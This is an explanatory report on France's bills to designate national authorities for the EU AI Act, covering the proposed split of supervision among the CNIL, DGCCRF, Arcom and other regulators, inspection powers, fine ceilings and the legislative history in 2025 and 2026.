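# France's bill to designate national authorities for the EU AI Act

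## What the AI Act requires France to set up

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It leaves much of its enforcement to public authorities that each member state must name. France had until 2 August 2025 to name its authorities. That year, the government drafted provisions to share the work among existing regulators, coordinated by the DGCCRF, the economy ministry's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control. No French law had yet designated any authority when the government presented a bill containing AI Act provisions on 25 November 2026.

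France was not the only state to be late. Each state must choose one office as its "single point of contact" for the public, other states and the European Commission. In April 2026, the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a contact for eight of the 27 states, three of them provisional, and none for the other nineteen, including France. Some of the unlisted states may have acted already, since the Commission was still working through the notifications. The Commission may open infringement proceedings against any state that missed the deadline.

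### Which AI the Act regulates

The Act sorts AI by use, and supervision follows those categories. Article 5 bans some practices outright, such as social scoring. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added bans on AI that produces realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. A provider, the company that puts the system on the market, breaks these bans if such output is the system's purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. A deployer, an organisation that uses the system, breaks them only if it uses the system to produce such output.

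High-risk systems are lawful but carry the heaviest duties, such as risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment before sale. Some are high-risk because of the product they belong to. For example, AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device or a lift can fall under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Others are high-risk because they are used in an area listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

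Article 50 imposes lighter transparency duties. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and providers of generative systems must mark the systems' output as artificial. Chapter V sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models on which chatbots and many other products run.

| Category | Rules apply from | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the two bans added in 2026 | National authorities, except for systems reserved to the AI Office |
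| General-purpose models (Chapter V) | 2 August 2025 | AI Office |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by generative systems already on sale | National authorities, with the same exception |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | National authorities, with the same exception |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | National authorities, normally those already in charge of the product |

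### The dates that moved in 2026, and those that did not

The last two dates in the table are new. Under the original Act, the Annex III rules would have applied from 2 August 2026 and the Annex I rules a year later. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and unrelated to the French omnibus bills, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. In recital 40, the European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay: neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. States that had not designated any authorities, including France, therefore contributed to the delay.

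Member states must still designate national authorities. In Article 70, which contains this duty, lawmakers rewrote only the paragraph on advice to businesses and kept the deadline of 2 August 2025. The chapters on governance and penalties have applied since that day, according to the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. A French authority would already have work to do because the bans and the transparency duties are in force. Only the high-risk part can wait until December 2027.

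Even then, the supervisors will not oversee every high-risk system at first. Under *Règlement (UE) 2026/1744 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

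Lawmakers also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which lists products that the Act governs mostly indirectly. The Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, and inspectors will check machines against that text. A French list of AI Act authorities therefore no longer needs an entry for machinery in the way it does for toys or medical devices.

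### What the AI Office enforces

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, and requires it to entrust that work to the AI Office, its own service for AI. France therefore does not need to create a regulator for these models.

The original Act gave the AI Office powers over AI systems, the finished products built on such models, when the same provider had developed both the system and the model. The 2026 version of *Article 75*, published in the European Commission's online guide, makes the AI Office the only supervisor of those systems. It also extends the office's remit to systems whose model comes from another company in the same group, and to any AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries.

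If a model developer sells a chatbot under its own name, the AI Office supervises the developer. If a French start-up licenses the developer's model and builds a recruitment tool on it, the start-up answers to a French authority, because the model and the tool come from unrelated companies. An employer who uses either product also answers to a French authority, because the AI Office's exclusive power covers deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group.

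National authorities still supervise some AI systems even when one company made both the system and its underlying model. These include AI related to the products in Annex I, AI in critical infrastructure, and AI for the administration of justice. A further exception applies to systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions, so lawyers could dispute how far the exception covers police and border systems. None of these exceptions applies to AI inside a very large platform or search engine.

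The transfer leaves national authorities with a supporting role. They must help the AI Office with inspections on their territory and, if a company obstructs an inspection, call in the police where necessary. The AI Office must warn the national authority before taking a system off that country's market. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can send the AI Office a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact. The AI Office then has four months to announce whether it will act. A state that has not named its contact has no settled way to send such a request.

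### The authorities France must name

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to designate at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. Notifying authorities approve and monitor the bodies that certify AI systems before sale. Market surveillance authorities check systems once they are on the market and can order their correction or withdrawal. A state may name several of each, but one market surveillance authority must serve as the single point of contact.

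The article also requires the authorities to have enough permanent staff with a deep understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. The state must review the authorities' resources every year. It must also report to the Commission on their funding and staffing every two years, and the first report was due on 2 August 2025. By 2 August 2027, each state's authorities must have at least one "regulatory sandbox" running, a supervised setting in which companies can try out new systems before launch. Several states may share one.

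How much choice France has in picking the authorities depends on how the AI is used. Article 74 of the AI Act sets defaults for two groups. For AI in most Annex I products, the default is the authority that already polices the product. For AI that banks or insurers use in direct connection with their financial services, it is the financial supervisor. A member state can depart from either default if it ensures coordination.

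Article 74(8) sets stricter rules for AI used in law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes, and for biometric systems used for those purposes. The supervisor must be a data protection authority (in France, the CNIL) or another body set up under the same conditions in EU law on police data, which include guarantees of independence. Lawmakers added that this supervision may not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity.

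For everything else, including AI in schools, hiring and critical infrastructure as well as most of Articles 5 and 50, France can choose which authority to designate. The Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows "any kind of public entity". Article 70 requires every authority to act independently and impartially, which may be hard for a directorate inside a ministry. However, Ireland's entry on the European Commission's list is a minister, which suggests that governments read this condition loosely. The listing is not a legal ruling, but it makes it hard to argue that a ministerial directorate such as the DGCCRF is ineligible from the start.

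Article 77 covers a different group of bodies, the existing public authorities that protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. Each state had to publish a list of them by 2 November 2024. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Austrian government's guide, explains that a body qualifies through supervisory or enforcement powers it holds under national legislation. Under the European Commission's *Article 77*, these bodies can access an AI system's documentation and, if the documents do not settle whether someone's rights have been infringed, ask for a technical test of a high-risk system.

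Before the 2026 amendments, a rights body could demand the documents itself and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now it sends its request to that authority, which must get the documents from the company if it does not have them. The amendments also removed the restriction to Annex III systems. The new procedure makes France's missing designations matter more, because a rights body there has nobody to send its request to. It can still question companies directly under any powers it has from other laws.

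### Why a directly applicable law still needs a French statute

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so France doesn't have to turn it into national law as it would a directive. Article 113 ends by making the Act "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". The original Article 5 bans have therefore applied to companies in France since February 2025, whatever the French Parliament does.

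The AI Act applies directly in France, but each member state must choose the authorities that enforce it. For example, the Act gives market surveillance authorities the power to obtain a provider's documentation and training data, but no French official holds that power until France designates an authority. States must also set their own rules on penalties, within the limits of Article 99.

In France, granting regulators their powers is largely a matter for Parliament, and a government announcement that a regulator will oversee a given use of AI does not allow it to inspect a company's records. Under the Constitution, only a statute can set the basic guarantees of civil liberties, and inspections of business premises affect those liberties. An organic law of January 2017 also requires a statute to set the powers of independent authorities such as the CNIL. DGCCRF inspectors can enter premises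 and demand documents only to enforce the laws that Parliament has entrusted to them.

The gap concerns only the AI Act. The Act leaves EU data protection law intact, so the CNIL can use its existing powers to enforce that law against a company whose AI system misuses personal data.

### What a DDADUE bill is

The government chose to fill the gap with a DDADUE bill (*diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne*, or "various provisions adapting to European Union law"). Such a bill makes the changes to French law that several unrelated EU directives and regulations require, so it may cover banking as well as energy or transport.

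Governments like to combine several EU texts in one bill because parliamentary time is scarce and a separate bill for each would take years to pass. Many of these texts need only a few technical articles in French law, and EU deadlines apply even when Parliament has no time available. But the AI articles then share their debate with many other subjects and can advance only as fast as the whole bill. The government can also remove them before Parliament sees them, as it did in 2025.

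Several texts share the generic label "DDADUE". The DDADUE law of 30 April 2025 (no. 2025-391) deals with economic and financial matters, the environment, energy, transport, health and the movement of persons. It designates no authority under the AI Act and is separate from the DDADUE bills that the government presented in November 2025 and November 2026.

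## Which French authority would supervise which AI systems

On 9 September 2025 the DGE, the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises, published the government's most detailed public plan for dividing up supervision. The plan is a table that matches each regulated use of AI with one or more existing authorities. According to a note on the table, it is subject to Parliament's acceptance as part of a bill. It is still a proposal, although the law firm Goodwin wrote in *French Governance of the European Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025) that the government had "established" the scheme.

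### The September 2025 scheme, row by row

The version below groups uses that have the same supervisors. Arcom is France's independent regulator of broadcasting and online communication, and the ACPR supervises banks and insurers.

| Category | Use of AI | Proposed authority |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Manipulative techniques; exploiting people's vulnerabilities | DGCCRF and Arcom |
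| | Social scoring | DGCCRF and CNIL |
| | Predicting who will commit a crime; building face databases by untargeted scraping; inferring emotions at work or school; sorting people by race or opinions from biometric data; live biometric identification for law enforcement | CNIL |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Systems that interact with people; generated audio, images, video or text; deepfakes | DGCCRF and Arcom |
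| | Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | CNIL |
| | Generated text informing the public on matters of public interest | Arcom |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | Toys | DGCCRF |
| | Medical devices; in vitro diagnostic devices | ANSM (medicines agency) and DGCCRF |
| | Radio equipment | ANFR (radio frequency agency) and DGCCRF |
| | Machinery; personal protective equipment | Labour directorate, agriculture ministry and DGCCRF |
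| | Pressure equipment | Risk prevention directorate and DGCCRF |
| | Gas appliances; equipment for explosive atmospheres | Risk prevention directorate |
| | Lifts | Housing directorate |
| | Cable cars and similar installations | Transport directorate |
| | Recreational boats and jet skis | Maritime directorate |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | Biometrics; employment; law enforcement; border control | CNIL |
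| | Education and training | CNIL for education, DGCCRF for vocational training |
| | Essential services | ACPR for financial services provided by financial institutions, CNIL for the rest |
| | Critical infrastructure | Senior defence and security officials in two ministries |
| | Administration of justice | Three top courts for systems that judicial authorities use, CNIL for the rest |
| | Democratic processes | CNIL and Arcom |

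AI-Regulation.com's *EU AI Act Implementation*, an analysis from early 2026, counts 17 authorities in the scheme. The CNIL would supervise 15 uses of AI, the DGCCRF 14, Arcom 7, and each of the others one to three.

Although their totals are similar, the CNIL would act alone far more often than the DGCCRF. The CNIL would be the only supervisor for ten uses and would have a defined part of three more. It would fully share only social scoring and democratic processes. The DGCCRF would share 12 of its 14 uses and act alone only on toys and vocational training. Arcom would act alone only on generated text about matters of public interest.

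The 2026 amendments to the AI Act have made parts of the table out of date. It no longer needs a row for machinery, and removing that row would leave the DGCCRF with 13 uses. The number of authorities would stay at 17, because the labour directorate and the agriculture ministry would still supervise protective equipment. The table also omits the two bans added in 2026, on intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Arcom could claim supervision of these bans because it regulates online content, and the CNIL could do so because a picture of an identifiable person is personal data.

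The scheme also names no notifying authority, so a French organisation that wants to certify biometric systems cannot tell from it where to apply for approval. Biometric systems are currently the only Annex III use that calls for outside certifiers, according to the preamble to the 2026 amendments.

### Why the government turned to existing regulators

The DGE published its table without giving reasons, but much of the table follows the AI Act's defaults for products and finance and its stricter rule for police, border, justice and election uses.

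Where the Act left it free to choose, the government seems to have assigned AI systems to regulators that already do related work. The DGCCRF already pursues companies that deceive consumers, Arcom oversees online communication, and the CNIL handles cases about personal data. *EU AI Act Implementation* points out that most companies would deal with their usual regulators, since the scheme creates no new authority. A new agency would have needed its own staff and budget, and companies would still have answered to the CNIL whenever their systems processed personal data.

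The ACPR would supervise only AI systems for financial services that financial institutions provide. The CNIL would supervise AI systems for the other essential services in Annex III, such as a public body's system for deciding who receives a benefit.

The Conseil d'État, the Cour de cassation and the Cour des comptes would supervise AI systems that judicial authorities put into service or use. They head the administrative courts, the civil and criminal courts, and the public-finance courts, respectively. Presumably each would supervise its own branch, although the table does not divide the work among them. This keeps outside regulators away from judges' decisions, in line with the Act, but a court could be both a user of AI and the authority that checks it.

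For critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, the government chose the senior defence and security officials (*hauts fonctionnaires de défense et de sécurité*) at the economy ministry and the ministry for regional planning and ecological transition. These officials advise their ministers on security and already handle sensitive information about essential operators. But they work inside the government, and the state owns some of those operators, including the electricity company EDF.

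### Who would coordinate 17 authorities

Two directorates of the economy ministry would share coordination. The DGCCRF would handle operational coordination and serve as the single point of contact. It would also represent France's market surveillance authorities in a subgroup of the European AI Board, the body in which member states advise the Commission on the Act. The DGE would handle strategy and hold France's seat on the board.

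The DGE also remains France's "single liaison office" for product rules, which the EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019 requires each state to have. France would therefore have two official contacts, and a foreign inspector with a question about an AI-equipped toy might have reason to write to either.

The table does not define "operational coordination". The DGCCRF could hardly give orders to all the other authorities, because EU law bars governments from telling data protection authorities how to do their work, and Arcom is also independent. The DGCCRF would probably circulate files, organise joint positions and pass on requests. For example, Arcom would have to go through the DGCCRF to ask the EU's AI Office to examine a chatbot that the office supervises.

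Two other bodies would provide technical help but have no supervisory role. ANSSI is the national cybersecurity agency, and PEReN is a state centre of expertise that helps authorities regulate digital platforms. *EU AI Act Implementation* argues that sharing their specialists would give every authority access to the same expertise and ease recruitment problems where budgets are small or candidates scarce. This matters most for smaller supervisors such as the housing directorate, which would cover only lifts and is unlikely to hire its own team of machine-learning engineers.

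### Four cases

Suppose a French start-up sells software that ranks job applicants' CVs using a model licensed from an unrelated company. The CNIL would be responsible for AI systems used in employment, so it would supervise both the start-up and the employers that use the software once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. The CNIL already enforces data protection law against these companies, so they would have one regulator for both sets of rules.

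Extra features could bring in other authorities. If applicants talk to a chatbot, the DGCCRF and Arcom would enforce the duty to tell them that it is a machine. If the software infers emotions from video interviews, it may break a ban already in force, which the CNIL would enforce.

A bank that develops its own system for scoring loan applicants would answer to the ACPR. Supervision is less clear if the bank buys the score from a software company that is not a financial institution, because the ACPR's remit covers only financial services provided by financial institutions. The CNIL might supervise the seller while the ACPR supervises the bank, and the two could disagree about the same system. A score based on customers' behaviour in unrelated parts of life might also amount to social scoring, which would fall under the DGCCRF and the CNIL.

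The DGCCRF would be the only authority supervising toys, but the 2026 amendments narrowed what counts as a safety component. The component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety, or its failure must endanger people or property. The European Parliament and Council excluded AI used only for convenience, user assistance or performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

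An AI system that stops a child's electric car before it hits a wall could therefore be high-risk, but only if EU toy rules required an outside body to assess the car. A system that only makes a doll tell stories normally would not be high-risk. The doll would still have to make clear that the child is talking to a machine, unless that is obvious, and the DGCCRF and Arcom would enforce this duty together. They would also enforce the ban on using a child's age to manipulate the child into harmful behaviour.

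The last case is a companion chatbot accused of manipulating lonely users into spending money they can't afford. If the company licensed its model from an unrelated developer, the AI Office is not in charge, and the case falls to both the DGCCRF and Arcom. A complaint about money looks like a consumer protection matter, so the DGCCRF would be the obvious authority to lead. But the chatbot might also push users towards a political cause or encourage self-harm, which is closer to Arcom's work on online content.

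The scheme doesn't settle which authority should open the investigation, whether one may act without the other, what happens if they disagree, or whether both may fine the company. EU law restricts punishing a company twice for the same conduct, so the first authority's decision could limit what the second can do. Parliament could solve this by naming a lead authority for each kind of complaint. It has good reason to do so soon, because the ban on manipulation already applies.

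### The dispute over decentralised supervision

The best argument for the scheme is that AI often fails in ways only a specialist would notice. An inspector who knows medical devices can judge better than a general AI inspector whether a diagnostic error is dangerous. Goodwin also considered the authorities' knowledge of their industries France's main advantage, and thought it could make the country an international benchmark.

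However, existing regulators can't always reuse information they gathered under other laws. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendments, authorities are expected to use information gathered under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act only if the company consents. Arcom enforces rules from both laws under the scheme, so it might have to ask a company for documents it already holds.

The main objection is that the authorities' responsibilities would overlap. Goodwin warned that authorities could interpret the Act differently and that companies active in several sectors would have to deal with several of them. The DGCCRF and Arcom would share three of the five transparency entries, so they could give a company conflicting answers about how to label the same video. The European Parliament and Council also asked the Commission and national authorities to prevent overlaps and inconsistent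 interpretations, but left states to decide how.

The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) attributed the consistent application of EU data protection law partly to the network of national supervisors, and asked whether that "golden age" of digital regulation was ending. The CNIL represents France in that network and enforces data protection law itself. Under the AI scheme, by contrast, the DGCCRF would represent 16 other authorities, some of which it cannot instruct.

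The authorities would also have uneven resources. Even an authority listed only once in the table would need the expert staff that Article 70 requires. Goodwin expected delays while each authority built that expertise. ANSSI and PEReN could test a system for a small directorate, but the directorate would still have to decide whether the results showed a breach and defend its decision in court.

Pooling staff is less likely to solve the problem of independence. The CNIL and Arcom are independent authorities, whereas the DGCCRF and the DGE answer to the economy minister, who is also responsible for helping French technology companies to grow. The DGE's work includes industrial policy. Investigating a prominent French AI company would test the impartiality of the DGCCRF's officials. A law barring ministers from giving instructions in individual AI cases would help.

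In July 2024 the CNIL and its European counterparts, acting through the European Data Protection Board, recommended that states have data protection authorities supervise AI used in policing, border control, justice and elections, and consider them for most of the other uses in Annex III. The Board cited their independence and their experience of assessing how technology affects fundamental rights. It also wanted them to serve as single points of contact. The French government followed much of the advice on Annex III but gave the contact role to the DGCCRF, possibly because much of the Act concerns product safety, which is far from the CNIL's usual work.

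Spain chose a more centralized model and created a dedicated AI supervision agency, AESIA, in 2023, but its government's draft AI law of March 2025 gave parts of the work to other bodies, including the data protection authority and the central bank. A central agency can give companies one main contact and concentrate scarce experts, but specialist supervisors are still needed. France could gain some of the same benefits by giving the DGCCRF clear powers to assign cases and set deadlines, while leaving the independent authorities free to decide the cases.

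### The designation articles of the 2026 bill

The economy minister presented the 2026 bill to the cabinet, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026). Its 52 articles cover very different subjects, and actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* (2026) lists the AI Act among them. The bill's designation articles could not be compared with the September 2025 scheme, so any of the allocations above may have changed. If the government copied the 2025 table unchanged, the two new bans would have no designated supervisor and France would still lack a notifying authority.

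## Inspection powers and penalties

The September 2025 scheme matched AI uses with regulators, but only legislation could give those regulators powers to inspect and impose penalties. The government's 2025 draft, which it sent to regulators for their opinion that summer, was meant to grant these powers from Article 23 onwards. It added AI Act duties to the codes under which each regulator already worked.

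### How the 2025 draft extended existing powers

The best-documented example is Article 23-4, on AI in radio equipment such as phones and wireless alarms. The article would have changed two provisions of the postal and electronic communications code. Arcep, the telecoms regulator, reviewed it in *Avis n° 2025-1765*, an opinion of 4 September 2025.

Article L. 40-1 sets out which inspectors may look for and record breaches of the rules on radio equipment. The draft would have let these consumer-protection, customs and tax inspectors establish breaches of the AI Act too. Article L. 43 covers the work of the frequency agency, ANFR, which the draft would have made one of France's market surveillance authorities for the AI Act. Both changes concerned only high-risk AI systems that are radio equipment or serve as its safety components.

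A customs officer checking a shipment of wireless alarms could then have recorded breaches of both the AI Act and the radio rules in the same visit.

Arcep found this a coherent way to assign powers, because the inspectors and the ANFR already enforced the rules on radio equipment. But the government had asked for Arcep's opinion on only one of the draft's AI provisions, Article 23-4, which gave Arcep no role.

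Arcep's summary of Article 23-4 also mentions no new power to fine, but it says a separate article on the cybersecurity of digital products would have extended the ANFR's powers to investigate and impose penalties. Another part of the draft may have covered the AI fines.

Amending existing codes lets inspectors keep familiar procedures that courts have already tested. But a company supervised by three authorities may face three sets of rules on inspections, hearings and appeals. Parliament may also have to amend several codes whenever the EU changes the AI Act, as it did in July 2026.

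### A case from complaint to appeal

If a rejected job applicant in 2028 suspected that a company's CV-ranking software marked women down, the CNIL would handle the case under the September 2025 scheme. EU law already provides for most of the steps, but French law has to specify who takes them and how.

| Step | EU rule | What French law must add |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | AI Act, Article 85 | An authority to receive it |
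| Request for documents | AI Act, Article 74 | Officials authorised to make it |
| Inspection and testing | AI Act, Article 74; Regulation 2019/1020 on market surveillance, Article 14 | Rules on entering premises |
| Finding of breach | AI Act, Article 79; Regulation 2019/1020, Article 18 | Who decides within each authority |
| Corrective order and withdrawal | AI Act, Article 79 | An authority empowered to issue them |
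| Fine | AI Act, Article 99 | Who may fine, and by what procedure |
| Appeal | AI Act, Article 99 | The court and the time limit |

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including a trade union or a competitor, can complain. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the AI Act sets no deadline for a reply. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, a complainant can go to court if the CNIL gives no update within three months. A complainant would therefore do well to rely on both laws.

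The CNIL could demand the documentation and training data for a high-risk AI system. It could demand the source code only if other checks had proved insufficient and it needed the code to assess whether the system met the high-risk requirements.

Inspectors could also test the software themselves, for example by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name. EU market surveillance law allows authorities to obtain samples under a cover identity. French law would govern how inspectors could enter the company's offices. Under French data protection law, the person in charge of the premises can normally object to a CNIL visit, and the inspectors then need a judge's permission. Parliament could use the same rule for AI inspections.

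If the tests confirmed the suspicion, the CNIL would have to explain its grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. It could then order the company to fix the problem within 15 working days. That is little time to retrain and recheck a model, so some companies would probably have to suspend sales while they worked on it.

If the company did not correct the software in time, the CNIL would have to restrict it, ban it or withdraw it from the French market. It would also have to inform the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objected within three months (30 days for a prohibited practice), EU law would treat the measure as justified, and the other states would have to take suitable measures of their own. A French decision could therefore end a company's sales across the EU, which might hurt the company more than a fine.

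The company could also face a fine, even if it had corrected the software. The AI Act guarantees a right to go to court but leaves the choice of court to each state. In France, a company challenges a CNIL fine directly before the Conseil d'État, but challenges a DGCCRF fine before an administrative tribunal and can then appeal. If Parliament kept these routes for AI cases, companies would have more chances to overturn a DGCCRF fine than a CNIL fine.

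EU lawmakers set more detailed enforcement rules for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The European Parliament and Council's *Train de mesures omnibus numérique sur l'IA* (2026) gives the office five years to act on a breach, lets it impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate, allows it to accept binding commitments and requires it to publish its decisions. French authorities will have to find equivalent rules in the codes they already apply, or the French Parliament will have to write them.

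### How large the fines can be

Article 99 of the AI Act sets three ceilings on fines, which INNOQ's *Article 99* summarises: €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information. The higher of the two figures normally applies, but small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, are subject to the lower one.

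The 2026 amendments kept the rule for small firms and added one for "small mid-caps", companies that are no longer small but not yet large. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, small mid-caps now get the lower figure for the two lesser ceilings, but still face the higher one for prohibited practices.

| Maximum fine for | Large company, €1 billion turnover | Small mid-cap, €100 million turnover | Small firm, €10 million turnover |
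|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €70 million | €35 million | €700,000 |
| Most other breaches | €30 million | €3 million | €300,000 |
| Misleading information | €10 million | €1 million | €100,000 |

For a large company with a turnover of €1 billion, the ceiling is 7% of turnover, or €70 million, because this is higher than the fixed amount of €35 million. For a small firm with a turnover of €10 million, the lower amount applies, so the ceiling is 7% of turnover, or €700,000.

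The European Parliament and Council wanted to ease the transition from small firm to small mid-cap, but the maximum fine for prohibited practices still rises sharply. A small firm with a turnover of €50 million risks a fine of at most €3.5 million. If it hires enough staff to become a small mid-cap, the maximum rises to €35 million, even if its turnover has not changed.

A subsidiary with ten employees generally does not count as a small firm if a large group controls it. In data protection cases, the EU's Court of Justice has calculated the maximum fine from the whole group's turnover. Courts may well do the same under the AI Act.

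Fines can be far below these ceilings. The authority must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the company acted deliberately. It must also consider whether the company reported the problem, cooperated and tried to limit the harm.

The €15 million tier covers only the duties listed in the original Article 99, including the main obligations of companies that use high-risk systems and the transparency duties. The list omits the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that banks must carry out before using AI to score borrowers. States must set their own penalties for breaches of unlisted duties, but the 2026 amendments let the AI Office fine the companies it supervises up to the same ceiling for such breaches.

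French law also needs new maximum fines, so adding the AI Act to the list of laws that DGCCRF inspectors enforce would not be enough. Under the consumer code, a company that fails to give consumers the required information before a contract can be fined up to €15,000. The fixed amount in the AI Act's middle tier of fines is €15 million.

### What the 2026 bill has to settle

Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne* lists four documents that the government published on 25 November 2026: the bill, its explanatory memorandum, an impact study and the Conseil d'État's opinion. The government chose to make the opinion public, according to the Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation*. Such opinions do not bind the government or Parliament.

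The bill's rules on AI fines are unconfirmed, as are the Conseil d'État's view of them and any government response. The 2025 draft is not a reliable guide to them, because the government had more than a year to change it. But the AI Act and existing French law show which questions the bill needs to settle.

The AI Act allows either courts or administrative authorities to impose fines. In France, an independent authority that fines companies must separate the people who bring a case from those who decide it. The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether laws comply with the Constitution, struck down Arcep's power to impose penalties in 2013 because the law did not guarantee this separation. The CNIL already has a separate committee for penalties, so Parliament could extend that committee's role to AI cases.

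The AI Act also lets each member state decide to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. This matters because many high-risk systems belong to public services, such as the police, schools and benefit offices. Under French data protection law, the CNIL can fine a local council or a public hospital but not the central state.

If Parliament used the same rule for AI, the CNIL could order the interior ministry to stop using an unlawful system but could not fine the ministry. One reason to exempt ministries is that fining them mostly moves public money from one budget to another. However, without the threat of a fine, the CNIL would depend more on publicity and the courts to make a ministry obey.

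The last question is how to avoid punishing a company twice under the AI Act and data protection law. Suppose a company with a turnover of €1 billion uses AI to infer job applicants' emotions from video interviews. This may be a prohibited practice under the AI Act, with a maximum fine of €70 million, and also a serious breach of data protection law, with a maximum fine of 4% of turnover, or €40 million.

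EU law sometimes allows two penalties for the same conduct. The Court of Justice has accepted them where the two laws pursue complementary aims, companies can foresee that both may apply, the authorities coordinate their cases, and the total is proportionate to the offence. The Conseil constitutionnel has gone further in French cases, holding that the combined penalties may not exceed the higher of the two maximums. If courts applied that principle here, the company would risk €70 million in total rather than €110 million.

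In this example, the CNIL could deal with both breaches together. Coordination would be harder if the DGCCRF fined a company for social scoring while the CNIL was investigating the same system under data protection law. The AI Act requires an authority to consider fines that others have already imposed for the same conduct, but this doesn't help while both cases are open. Parliament could require each authority to notify the other when it opens a case.

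## How the provisions left one bill and returned in another

The government took the AI provisions out of its 2025 bill before Parliament saw it, then put them back by amendment three months later. The Senate adopted them in February 2026, but the bill was still not law on 3 December 2026. By then the government had presented a second bill that also covers the AI Act.

### A late start in 2025

The government consulted regulators over the summer of 2025. According to Arcep's opinion, the DGE wrote to Arcep, the telecoms regulator, about different parts of the draft on 23 June, 8 and 10 July and 4 August. The opinion lists the AI provisions last, so the DGE probably sent them with the 4 August letter, two days after the EU deadline for naming authorities. Arcep registered that letter on 26 August and gave its opinion on 4 September.

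The DGE published the September 2025 scheme five days later, the day after the National Assembly voted out François Bayrou's government. Bertuzzi (2025), in *France eyes decentralized EU AI Act enforcement in draft national law*, reported that the turmoil left the bill's passage uncertain, but that Parliament was expected to treat the bill as a technical file, which would keep it out of party quarrels and speed it up.

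The government presented the bill in cabinet on 10 November 2025 (Arcep, 2026), without the designations. Article 24 would instead have added a single article to a 2004 law on the digital economy, making AI systems subject to the AI Act, although they already were because the Act applies directly.

### Why the government removed the provisions

The DGE gave the official explanation to Marie-Lise Housseau, one of the senators who examined the bill in committee. According to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires économiques* (Duplomb, Gremillet and Housseau, 2026), the Conseil d'État reviewed the draft and found that the drafting was unfinished and that nothing in it prevented several authorities from punishing a company for the same conduct.

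The government therefore withdrew the designations but kept Article 24 so that the authorities could be added later by amendment. In France, an amendment must have at least an indirect link to the bill it changes, and keeping an article on the AI Act, even an empty one, made that link easier to establish.

This account of the advice comes from the DGE rather than the Conseil d'État itself, but it is easier to believe because it does not make the government look good.

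*Contexte*, a French political news outlet that *EU AI Act Implementation* cites, gave a different reason, reporting that France was under pressure from transposition deadlines and would finish regulating AI later. The two explanations are compatible, because repairing the AI articles would take weeks and France could not delay the rest of the bill, which dealt with about 75 EU texts, for that long.

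EU law may also have influenced the choice, because delaying the directives carried a greater financial risk than delaying the AI articles. When a state fails to transpose a directive, the Commission can ask the Court of Justice for a financial penalty the first time it brings the case. The Court can penalise a state for failing to name authorities under a regulation such as the AI Act only after the state has ignored a first judgment.

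### The Senate restores the designations

The government chose the accelerated procedure, which lets it call a joint committee of both chambers after one reading in each. The Senate's economic affairs committee examined the bill on 4 February 2026. It adopted 135 amendments but left Article 24 unchanged and asked the government to supply the missing authorities. The Sénat's *Ddadue 2026* (2026), a summary of the committee's work, calls a full-chamber debate by senators on the division of powers "indispensable".

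The provisions returned in another bill on 17 February. The Sénat's *Adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne* (2026), the official summary of that day's sitting, lists 13 government amendments on the AI Act. One added rules on coordination to Article 24, and the other 12 each created a new article. Most of the new articles followed the September 2025 scheme.

Housseau supported the amendments. She found the system complex but coherent, and said that France could not implement the AI Act until it had designated authorities. Other senators objected mainly to the way the government had introduced the amendments. Vincent Louault, who voted for them, complained that the government had tabled a dozen without an impact study, and warned that the public would blame senators for any serious mistake in them.

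His complaint points to a weakness in the government's approach. A government bill normally needs an impact study and an opinion from the Conseil d'État, but an amendment needs neither. The government had removed the provisions because of the Conseil d'État's criticism and could reinsert a corrected version without a second review.

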